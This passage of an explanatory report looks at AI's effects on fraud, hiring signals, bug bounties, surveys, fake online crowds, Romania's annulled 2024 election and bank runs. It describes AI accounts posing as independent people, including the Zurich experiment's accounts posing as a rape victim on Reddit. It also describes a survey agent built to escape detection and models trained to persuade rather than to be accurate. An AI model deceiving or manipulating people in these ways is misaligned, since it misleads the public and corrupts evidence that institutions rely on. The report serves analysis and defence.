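Losses reported to the FBI up to 2025 show no sign that AI set off an explosion of fraud. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. In the next three years they rose by 21%, 33% and 26%. Losses from business email compromise, the fraud in which imitating a boss's voice ought to help most, were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses from investment fraud almost doubled in the same period, and AI may have contributed, but so may the price of Bitcoin. Criminals may also have taken a few years to learn the new tools.

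### Why this has not been a catastrophe

If a catastrophe means losing $10 billion in a year, AI-assisted fraud already qualifies on either of the two estimates, though few people would call it a catastrophe. Even the full $442 billion is less than half of 1% of annual world output, which is well over $100 trillion.

Fraud mostly moves money without destroying it. If a scammer takes $5,000 from a nurse, someone else can spend the money and she can still work, whereas a pandemic that kills her also deprives society of her work. The direct loss to society from fraud is the resources it uses up, such as the scammers' time and the money and effort people spend on precautions, which may be worth much less than the sum stolen.

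But a transfer of money can still cause a large loss of wellbeing. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. On that assumption, a household that loses $5,000 out of $30,000 loses about a hundred times as much wellbeing as a gang boss with $3 million gains from it. In Gallup's survey, 46% of respondents from affected households said the scam had caused at least moderate financial hardship, as did 58% of those earning less than $80,000 a year. Scams also cause losses that are nobody else's gain, such as the suffering of the captives in the compounds. During one FBI operation in 2025, agents referred 38 scam victims for suicide intervention.

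Losses are also spread across millions of people and over time. Gallup estimates that scammers took money from about 15 million American adults in 2025, and the median loss in its survey was $500. Such a loss can leave a poor family short for the month, but it does not make a bank or an employer fail. Even at Arup, the fraud did not affect the firm's financial stability or operations, according to a company statement quoted by Dezeen.

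Refunds and insurance spread some losses further. They cover less than one might expect, since in two-thirds of Gallup's cases the victim recovered nothing.

### How banks, telecoms firms and police have responded

Once a victim has sent money, speed matters most in recovering it. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to stop payments in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters had tried to take. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

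Another FBI programme, Operation Level Up, identifies people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency scams and warns them. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that it saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Abroad, American and Indian police carried out 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres that year and made about 175 arrests, few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people in the industry.

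Banks know more about scams than the police do, because victims tell them first. In Gallup's survey, 55% of cases reached a bank and 18% reached state or local police. American Banker's *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* describes a dispute in the United States over whether banks should get legal protection for sharing data or have to refund more victims. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule gives banks a reason to question a strange payment before it goes through.

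Telecoms rules have so far been weaker. In February 2024 the American communications regulator ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the existing limits on automated calls, a ruling that affects lawful businesses more than criminals. Hong Kong requires people to register SIM cards in their real names, but it still recorded 20,760 cases of deception in the first half of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier and nearly half of all recorded crime, according to the Hong Kong government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud*. The number might have grown faster without registration.

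Social media companies could stop many scams before they start, but they earn money from them. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

Hong Kong's police suggest confirming any request for money with a phone call. This takes a few minutes and works just as well against a perfect deepfake, as long as the number comes from somewhere other than the caller. They also suggest asking a suspicious caller to turn their head and watching for glitches, but this will probably stop working as deepfakes improve. AI can help defenders as well. In the study by Heiding's group, one of Anthropic's models recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms.

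### What could make it worse

Fraud could become a catastrophe through growth alone. If global losses rose by 26% a year, as losses reported to the FBI did in 2025, they would grow from $442 billion to $1.4 trillion in five years, or about 1% of the world's output. If that money were destroyed, the loss would be comparable to a mild recession, but most of it would pass from victims to criminals. For fraud to grow that fast, criminals would also need many more ways to move money, which is the stage where AI helps least.

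How the proceeds of fraud are spent could matter more than how large they are. The FBI reports that North Korea has sent thousands of people to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and that their wages help fund its weapons programme. Fraud that funds weapons does more than transfer money, because it is also a risk factor for catastrophe.

Losses could also come all at once. Deceiving fifteen million people about the same bank in one week, or a few employees at the companies that settle payments between banks, could do damage far beyond the sum stolen. Criminals who want to keep stealing have little reason to break the financial system they steal through, but a hostile government might have reason to.

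The harm to honest people is harder to see in the statistics. One woman told Gallup that after losing money to a fake advertisement, she found the necklace she wanted for her daughter on another site and was afraid to buy it. If the second seller was honest, he lost a sale because of someone else's fraud. Unlike the stolen money, which the scammer gains, a lost sale leaves both buyer and seller worse off. No one has measured how much trade is lost this way.

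## Job applications and the loss of informative signals

A shopper can't tell an honest shop from a fake one by its website, since both can put up the same one. Employers have the same trouble with job applicants, because anyone can claim to be good at the work. Employers can't see ability directly, but Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how they can infer it from a degree. Able people find a degree easier to get, so having one is evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it indicates.

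### A letter that takes an hour

A cover letter can work in the same way. Suppose 100 people want a job and 20 of them would do it well. A letter tailored to the job takes each of those 20 one hour to write, because they understand the work, and takes each of the other 80 four hours. If everyone is willing to spend up to three hours for a chance at the job, only the 20 able applicants will write, so the employer can identify them by their letters.

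Then AI cuts the time it takes to write a letter to five minutes for everyone. All 100 people write one, and only one in five letter-writers is able, which is what the employer would have guessed without any letters.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letters the employer receives | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that a letter-writer is able | 100% | 20% |
| Average number of interviews to find an able applicant | 1 | about 5 |
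| What sending a letter is worth to an applicant | 3 hours | 36 minutes |

The value in the last row falls because five times as many people now compete for the same job. An application worth thirty-six minutes of effort still justifies five minutes' work, but not an hour's, so even the able applicants stop writing their own letters.

The new letters may well be better than the old ones, but they carry no information because less able applicants no longer need more time than able ones to write them. AI need not always remove that difference. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, a podcast episode about his research, that AI can blur a signal under some conditions and sharpen it under others. If less able applicants still needed four hours because they couldn't tell a good draft from a bad one, the letter would be as informative as before and take able applicants almost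 no time.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on which of these happens comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers around the world bid for them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short letter.

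To measure how well a letter fitted the job, the researchers had one of Meta's language models score it on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. The five questions about tailoring counted double. A letter copied almost word for word from another of the worker's applications got no points for tailoring.

Before the release of ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by an estimated $25.67, on jobs where the average bid was about $150. From late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent cut was an estimated $14.85.

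Employers had good reason to value the letters at first, because a letter was a rough measure of effort and effort predicted good work. Workers applied only about a minute and a half, on average, after opening a job post, but the same worker's letters scored higher when she took longer. Workers who took longer over the application were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the website gave paying members a tool that wrote application letters with one click. Letters written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on the AI-written letters got lower scores. In the later period, a high-scoring letter no longer predicted a five-star rating.

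Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over eight months of 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in wording between the letter and the job post. After the tool arrived, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before reacted more strongly than those who had not.

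The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they trusted everyone's letters less. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who wrote their own letters benefited less from the effort because other applicants used AI.

Recruiters may be able to recognise good human writing in longer applications. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standardised passages that influence recruiters less. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. The study still concludes that AI makes letters less informative overall.

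### Who gets the job without letters

The data contain no direct measure of ability, so they can't show whether employers now hire worse workers. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability with a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort, and more able workers find the effort easier. They then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

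Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, and without letters workers had to compete harder on price. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. The combined loss was about 1%.

The figures of 19% and 14% depend heavily on the model. They apply to a market where letters carry no information and nothing replaces them, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave letters more than half their former weight. The model also assumes that employers don't treat a high price as a sign of quality. If they do, able workers have another way to stand out, and the true effect is smaller.

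The market kept working after employers lost a signal they had relied on. Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in wages, or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed, in the five months after the tool arrived. The simulation could still be right, because workers had used the tool for only about one letter in six, and different workers may have been doing the jobs even if the number completed stayed the same.

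### Bug reports and surveys

Large numbers of false signals can also use up the time of the people who check them. This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and game consoles. From 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a genuine security flaw, and it paid more than $100,000 for 87 flaws. Writing a detailed report used to take skill, so detail was a fair sign that the reporter had found a real flaw.

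In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Although the project received only about two reports a week, they wore out its small team, because a false report takes a minute to generate and can take hours to disprove. Most of the false reports were not obviously AI-written, but Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of their authors.

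He tried several defences, which he described in a talk reported by LWN, a news site about free software. When he required people to declare their use of AI, the first three or four did so and then everyone stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

A few months later, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, even though almost everyone submitting reports now used AI. Ending the rewards may have contributed, but people from more than 25 other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the change.

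The workload still got worse, and by the time of a later post, *The pressure*, more than one report was arriving each day. With two reports a week and 5% of them genuine, the project would find about one vulnerability every ten weeks, whereas with seven a week and 15% genuine it finds about one a week, and each needs a fix and a public notice. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on the reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Good reports make curl safer, but they take even more of his time than the worthless ones did.

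Online surveys have a different weakness, because researchers pay strangers to answer questions, discard careless answers, and assume that a coherent response comes from a person. Westwood (2025) tested this assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* by building an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. Its answers were coherent and plausible enough to escape detection, and he concluded that the assumption is no longer tenable.

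A small number of fake respondents can badly distort a survey's estimate of something rare. Suppose 1% of people have used a certain drug, and 50 of the 1,000 responses to a survey come from AI agents that answer yes half the time. About 10 of the 950 people and 25 of the agents answer yes, so the estimated rate is 3.5%, more than three times the true rate.

Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many survey responses come from agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that he overstates the danger and conflates distinct risks. The journal that published his article rejected the reply, and one co-author works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, but neither fact makes the criticism wrong. Verasight, which runs surveys and so has an obvious interest in the matter, claims in *Solving the “existential threat of large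 language models to online survey research”* (2025) that solutions already exist.

The curl team lost time but very little information, because it could eventually tell whether each report was true by checking it against the code. Survey researchers have nothing to check a fake answer against, so they lose information, but they lose hardly any time because a fake answer takes no longer to process than a real one. Employers on Freelancer.com lost some time and some information. The average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers seem to have looked at about 17 instead of 12.

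### When real evidence looks fake

When some job applicants used AI to write their letters, those who wrote their own lost credibility. The same can happen to genuine evidence when fakes become common. This helps anyone who wants to deny something true, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10,000 politicians take bribes, and that genuine videos expose 200 of them. If fakes are hard to make, forgers might produce convincing videos of 9 of the 9,000 honest politicians. Then 200 of the 209 bribery videos are real, or 96%. If AI makes forgery easy and there are 900 fakes, only 200 of the 1,100 videos are real, or 18%. The genuine videos are as good as before, but a guilty politician can now claim that his is a deepfake, and a careful viewer with no other evidence should probably believe him.

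*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how well such denials work. Participants in the United States read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by different responses from the politician. Some suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents for spreading lies.

Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician across party lines, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. Schiff and colleagues found that they worked against written reports but largely failed against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and in another experiment a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain in support.

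These results are mostly reassuring, but the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, when a convincing fake video was much harder to make. If people trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, denials may now work against video as well. A new experiment with the same design could test this. The participants also judged a politician after a single story, but in real life they would hear the denial many times, along with the replies to it.

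### Replacements and who pays for them

People usually stop relying on a signal soon after it stops working. On Freelancer.com, employers discounted letters within a month of the tool's arrival. The curl project took longer. Its trouble began in the second half of 2024 and the bounty lasted until January 2026, but the project kept fixing bugs throughout. The loss of signals could cause a catastrophe only if they failed faster than institutions could replace them, or failed where no replacement exists.

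Employers turned mainly to reputation. Cui and colleagues found that callbacks became 22% more strongly linked to workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $28 to an applicant before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. This shift may explain why employers kept filling jobs at the same rate.

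Employers can judge workers by reputation at little cost, but this shuts out newcomers, who struggle to get the first job that would earn them a review. Even before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for one who had never been hired on the site, other things equal. A good letter was one of the few ways a newcomer could make up that difference. The alternative is to work for very little. Galdin and Silbert's model implies that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to get hired, probably because a first review is valuable, but not everyone can afford to work at a loss. School-leavers and university applicants may have even less to show in place of a letter.

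Employers who know less about individuals might also judge them more by nationality. On this website, they preferred workers from continental Europe to otherwise similar workers from South Asia by about $75. But in the simulation without letters, hiring rates changed far less for these groups than for able and less able workers. This danger therefore seems smaller than the danger to newcomers.

Interviews are harder to fake than letters, but they take time for both sides. In the example with 100 applicants, the employer needs about five interviews instead of one. That is little extra effort when hiring someone for ten years, but far too much for a coding job that typically pays $100. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs instead, which let employers see the work itself. Applicants then bear more of the burden, because they have to prove themselves again to each new employer.

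A fee could make submitting a report costly again. If reporting a bug required a $50 deposit, refundable for genuine reports, someone who was right 80% of the time would lose an average of $10 per report, and someone who was right 2% of the time would lose $49. Stenberg considered charging reporters but decided against it because international payments are a nuisance and a charge would deter some people with genuine findings. Fifty dollars is an hour's pay for some programmers and a week's for others, so a fee selects for wealth as well as confidence. Ending the bounty instead removed the reward for everyone, including honest researchers who had earned money from it.

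Verified identity would make bans easier to enforce and stop one person from answering the same survey repeatedly. But it would exclude people without the right documents, and it would probably make others less honest about drug use or crime. It can't show that the verified person, rather than a chatbot, wrote the answers. Criminals can also get around it with stolen identities, as the North Korean remote workers did.

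For photographs and video, the usual proposal is a provenance record, a digital signature that a camera attaches to a file to show where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. This could protect a news agency with new equipment very well. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone would have no record, and neither would someone whose messaging app removed it. As provenance records become more common, these people's recordings will look more suspicious, and the police will find it easier to call them fake.

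## Fake crowds, a cancelled election and bank runs

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This used to be a fair guide, because an opinion needed many people behind it to look popular. AI can now create that appearance without them.

When cover letters stopped being informative, employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. A society has no such replacement for a trusted election result or for confidence that banks can repay depositors. The losing side accepts a result partly because it expects everyone else to, and depositors leave their money in a bank partly because they expect others to. A fake crowd that changed these expectations could do serious damage even if it changed few people's own opinions.

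### How a fake crowd would work

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the most worrying version. An AI swarm is a set of AI-run accounts that pose as independent people while working towards a shared goal. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, writes in its own style and adapts to the replies it gets. The swarm can operate on several platforms at once with little human supervision. Older bot networks posted much the same text on a schedule, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. That method works badly against accounts that differ in slang, tone and posting times.

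The swarm would join communities that have little in common and argue for the same view in each, to make it seem widely supported. It would also like its own posts so that recommender systems show them to more people. Real users would then shift towards the apparent majority view and repeat it.

Fake accounts can mislead even a reader who reasons soundly, because she miscounts how many people she is listening to. Suppose ten people on a local forum discuss whether a factory is polluting the river. Eight say it is and two say it isn't. The reader has no opinion of her own and thinks each of them has a 60% chance of being right. If the ten made up their minds independently, each person's opinion multiplies the odds in favor of that opinion by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The accusers outnumber the defenders by six, so the odds that the factory is polluting the river are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and she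 should be 92% sure. But if one operator runs six of the eight accounts, and would have posted the same thing whatever the truth, the genuine posters are split two against two and she should be only 50% sure.

The evidence for this mechanism gets weaker at each step.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI accounts pass as people | Observed on a real forum |
| The accounts coordinate by themselves | Observed in laboratory simulations |
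| An opinion looks more popular than it is | Observed with paid people and simple bots |
| People move towards the apparent majority | Observed in experiments where little was at stake |
| Institutions lose the trust they need to work | Predicted |

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users are keen debaters who read replies closely, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

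A single fake vote can start people following a crowd. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave one fake upvote to randomly chosen comments on a news website, and those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such effect, because other users corrected them. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, which Schroeder's group cites, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a group's established convention. But the convention was a name for a picture, and participants earned money by matching each other, whereas people have far more reason to resist changing their views on abortion or immigration.

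The best-known attempt to do this to a real electorate seems to have failed. During the 2016 American campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and that a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on what human operators can do. This is only a partial answer, because if the posts mostly reached one small group, the agency lacked a wider audience, and producing more posts would not have helped. An AI swarm that worked its way into other communities might overcome this.

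A fake crowd might influence people who never read its posts. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder's group thinks the sites are mainly meant for software that collects text for training AI models, so that people will later get the claims from chatbots they trust.

The group calls its explanations of how swarms could cause political harm "conditional claims". These explanations depend on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement, and people may respond to swarms by moving to smaller communities or returning to professional journalism.

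### The vote that Romania cancelled

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Weeks earlier, polls had given him only a few percent. He said he had spent nothing on his campaign.

Ten days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu. Two days later, on December 6, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, 48 hours before the runoff (Newsday, 2024). Elena Lasconi, the reformist due to face Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the decision, although it removed her opponent.

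*Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* summarises the declassified files. According to its summary, 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts became highly active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had been largely dormant since. Their posts were coordinated through a channel on Telegram, a messaging app.

Much of the remaining promotion came from paid influencers. In videos that each drew between 100,000 and half a million views, they talked about the need for a strong candidate or asked what sort of leader should come next, without naming anyone. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* reports that Georgescu's name then appeared in the comments more often than any other candidate's. To viewers who read the comments, many strangers had apparently all thought of the same man. This is very close to the apparent consensus described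 in the theory of swarms, but no swarm was needed to produce it. VSquare reports that a network of real users also took part, and Fox News reports that one TikTok user allegedly paid others more than $381,000 to promote Georgescu.

The court cited the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign, along with interference by "state actors", according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*. It also found that one candidate had improperly received preferential treatment. Separately, cyberattacks hit the election systems, but Romanian intelligence said in a file described by Infosecurity Magazine that they had reached only a mapping server linked to the electoral register, which is not evidence that anyone altered votes.

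Very little of the alleged campaign depended on generative AI. Its known parts are old accounts, coordinated volunteers, hired influencers and money. AI may have written some of the comments, but people could have written them cheaply enough. TikTok's recommender, which determined how many people saw the videos, is the only AI system that certainly mattered.

### What investigators found later

Within weeks, Cenusa (2024) reported in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* that the tax authorities had traced the money for the TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party in government. The party had apparently meant to damage a rival and helped Georgescu by mistake. Cenusa went too far in concluding that this exonerated the Kremlin, since Russian accounts could have exploited a hashtag that a Romanian party paid for.

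Prosecutors charged Georgescu with six offences in February 2025, including false declarations about his campaign's finances, but none of the charges concerned the TikTok campaign. They also charged an alleged sponsor of the campaign, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000.

In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, alleged that Russia had run a large operation using bots and trolls (Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*). He indicted Georgescu and brought a case against 21 others, but the allegations remain unproven. According to *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*, President Nicușor Dan said the authorities had proof only then that Russia had interfered through advertising, in the form of accounts and companies based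 in Russia. If he is right, the court annulled the vote nine months before the state could prove that part of its case.

None of these inquiries established how many votes the campaign won, but it did not need to win many to affect the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so he would have missed the runoff if one in six of his voters had stayed at home. No one knows whether online videos persuaded that many people, and many of his supporters were angry at the established parties for their own reasons.

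### Whether the cure did more harm

Romania Insider writes that the annulment seriously damaged Romanians' trust in the democratic process, even though the court thought it necessary. But the manipulation and the annulment became public within days of each other, so a fall in trust after December 2024 could have been caused by either.

The repeat election gives some indirect evidence. Georgescu and George Simion, another far-right candidate, had won 37% between them in November. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing again, and Simion won 41% in the first round in May 2025, so the annulment clearly did not persuade their voters that they had been tricked. On the other hand, turnout rose from 53% in the annulled round to about 65% in the new runoff, which Dan won. This suggests that people had not given up on elections.

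The annulment probably harmed trust more than the manipulation had, because everyone could see a court cancel a vote, while the case against the campaign rested on intelligence files that voters had to trust without being able to check. But the damage might have been much worse and harder to repair if Georgescu had become president and proof of Russian help had emerged a year later.

The precedent is also dangerous. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some manipulators may want to be exposed, since exposure also spreads confusion. They also fear that swarms could make emergency measures, such as postponing an election, seem acceptable. If a court will cancel a vote because a fake crowd supported the winner, a party that expects to lose has a reason to pay for a fake crowd that supports its opponent. AI makes this cheaper and makes it harder to prove who paid. A published standard for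 how much manipulation justifies an annulment, and how strong the proof must be, would make this tactic harder to use.

### A run takes hours

A bank run can turn a false belief into a real loss much faster than an election can. Suppose 100 people each keep $100 in a bank. The bank has lent the money out, and its loans are worth $10,500 if it waits for repayment but only $9,000 if it has to sell them today. Everyone gets paid if only a few people withdraw, but if they all do, the first 90 are paid in full and the last ten get nothing. So a depositor who knows that a rumour about the bank is false should still withdraw her money if she expects enough others to believe it. A fake crowd of frightened customers might be enough to make her expect that.

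The run on Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, shows how fast a run can be. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but the authorities closed it before those withdrawals could go through. The two amounts together equaled 81% of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022, according to Banking Dive. The largest American bank failure before it, Washington Mutual's in 2008, had built up over several weeks.

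The bank's customers had good reasons to leave, and no fake crowd caused the run. Michael Barr, then in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, called the case a textbook example of mismanagement. Barr (2025) explains in *Managing Financial Crises* that the bank had more than $150 billion in uninsured deposits and had arranged only about $5 billion in collateral for emergency loans.

Social media seems to have worsened the run. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks already discussed heavily on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. The number of people paying attention predicted losses, but the negativity of the tweets did not. A swarm might therefore be able to start a run by getting all of a bank's large customers to look at the bank in the same hour, without convincing any of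 them that it is failing. Cookson told Kiplinger that the effect was mostly confined to banks whose deposits were already at risk.

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that March, far more than the two that failed at the time. But many banks with equally weak finances had no run, and those that did were disproportionately publicly traded, so everybody could watch their share prices fall. This is the best reason to take the threat seriously, because although a rumour probably can't bring down a sound bank, it might affect which weak banks fail and when.

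### What depositors say they would do

In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tested AI-made rumours about banks on 500 UK residents. After seeing them, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely. Tech Monitor reports a resulting projection that a thousand advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw a total of £3.3 million, based on an average balance of £8,267. The study also estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

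These projections assume that people would do what they say they would. The figure of 405 withdrawals per 1,000 people requires everyone who answered "extremely likely" to act, along with about a quarter of those who answered "somewhat likely". It also requires everyone who is shown the advertisement to read it as carefully as a survey participant would. In the persuasion experiment on Meta's platforms, fewer than 1% of people accepted an offer of a dollar to chat. If one person in 100 read the rumour, and one in ten of those who meant to move their money actually did, the thousand advertisements would move about £3,300, a thousandth of the projected sum. Both rates are guesses, as is the projections' assumption that no such discounts are needed.

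The survey also asked the wrong people. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits on the first day. To match that, a British bank with £100 billion in deposits would have to lose £24 billion, equal to the average balances of 2.9 million customers. Nearly all of those balances would have been well within the government's guarantee, then £85,000 per person, so the customers would have had little to gain by withdrawing their money. Cipriani and colleagues found that relatively few, very large depositors drove the runs of 2023. An attacker would do better to deceive a few hundred company treasurers, who manage uninsured deposits and often know each other.

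The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the threat as a hazard because no such run had happened. The study gave one example of a collapse it said online manipulation had accelerated, that of First Republic Bank in 2023. Barr blames the bank's failure on rapid deposit withdrawals and loan losses.

False rumours have started bank runs without AI. In June 2014, Bulgarians received emails and text messages warning that their banks were about to fail. Within hours, customers withdrew about €400 million from First Investment Bank, one of the country's largest. The government called it a deliberate attack. Another large bank had collapsed a week earlier, so people had a reason to believe the messages. The state lent First Investment Bank enough to pay everyone, and the bank survived.

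Governments can stop a bank run quickly if people believe them. On Sunday, March 12, 2023, American officials promised that all depositors at the two failed banks would have their money on Monday, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their government bonds. According to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the extraordinary outflows lasted only two days. The rescue worked because people trusted an official announcement, and it would work less well in a country where people had learned to suspect that any such announcement is a deepfake. In the worst case, a rumour would strike many weak banks at once in such a country. That could produce something like the crisis of 2008, in which millions of Americans lost their homes or jobs, but in days rather than years.

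### Slower damage

Some AI safety researchers worry less about sudden shocks than about a gradual decline in how well societies think. They argue that friends and partners influence people far more than advertisements do, because people spend so much time with them, but no propagandist today can befriend a whole population. AI companions and assistants could make that kind of influence possible on a large scale. It is also easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain correctly, because any user can report whether an answer convinced them, but often only an expert can tell whether it was right.

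Movements and governments would then use these tools, first on their own members. A church or a party could keep its followers more loyal and give their children tutors who never express a doubt. Movements that tried hardest to recruit and keep members would gain them from the rest. Censorship would also become much cheaper for governments, since one official with AI could do the work of hundreds. The result might be a few very powerful ideologies, or many whose followers no evidence can persuade.

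AI persuasion is therefore a risk factor in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense, and not only for pandemics. Two countries whose citizens agree on no facts will find it harder to compromise before a war. A government that can find and isolate its critics early might never face an organised opposition, so its mistakes could last for generations. These things could happen without anyone going mad. Most people who make this argument expect AI persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve too, and some think the danger is clearly smaller than that of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

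The argument gives more reason to think that small advantages matter than that they matter soon. Suppose a hypothetical movement loses 5% of its members each year and recruits as many. If AI cuts the losses to 3% and raises recruitment to 6%, the movement grows by 3% a year. At that rate it is only 16% larger after five years and takes 23 years to double. If its rivals get the same tools, it may not grow at all. An effect would have to be several times larger to transform a society within five years.

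It is also unclear whether AI will make people easier or harder to manipulate. People can use the same models to check claims, find errors and understand the other side. The overall effect depends on whether AI improves persuasion more than it improves judgement, which nobody has measured.

The argument is strongest for authoritarian states, which can shut down a debate and so don't need to win it. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that people working for the Chinese government posted about 448 million social media comments a year under false identities. The comments praised the country and changed the subject, and rarely argued with critics. AI could write such comments very cheaply, and their quantity matters more than how persuasive they are.

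### Why the flood may not matter

Sceptics of AI propaganda reply that propaganda is already plentiful. A single energetic opponent of vaccines writes more than most people will ever read, and others write versions for liberals, conservatives and worried parents. Readers' limited attention restricts the influence of this material, as in the persuasion experiments, and a million chatbots would not increase that attention.

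Swarms are meant to solve this by approaching people and posing as their friends. But people are used to strangers who want something from them. Well-known writers already deal with many people who feign friendship to promote a cause, and they cope by listening mostly to people they know or whom others vouch for. Online groups also have their own jargon and habits, which outsiders struggle to copy. If the problem got bad enough, platforms could charge a small fee per account, which a real person could afford but the owner of 10,000 bots might not.

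Using bots to influence people could also backfire if they were found out. Someone who learned that a friend of a year was a bot advertising a soft drink would probably never buy that drink again. So sceptics expect most bots to sell things or run cryptocurrency scams instead. If propaganda bots do work, the side with the most money and the support of the platforms will probably have the best ones. That would make official opinion harder to challenge, which may be a worse danger than the spread of wild falsehoods.

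In the Zurich experiment, the AI accounts got past one of the internet's more attentive communities, so social filters are weaker than sceptics hoped. When the moderators revealed the experiment, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. But this backlash came only because the researchers owned up. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms may also be slow to act, because fake accounts add to the engagement figures that bring in advertising, though too many bots would drive users away.

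### Elections since 2024

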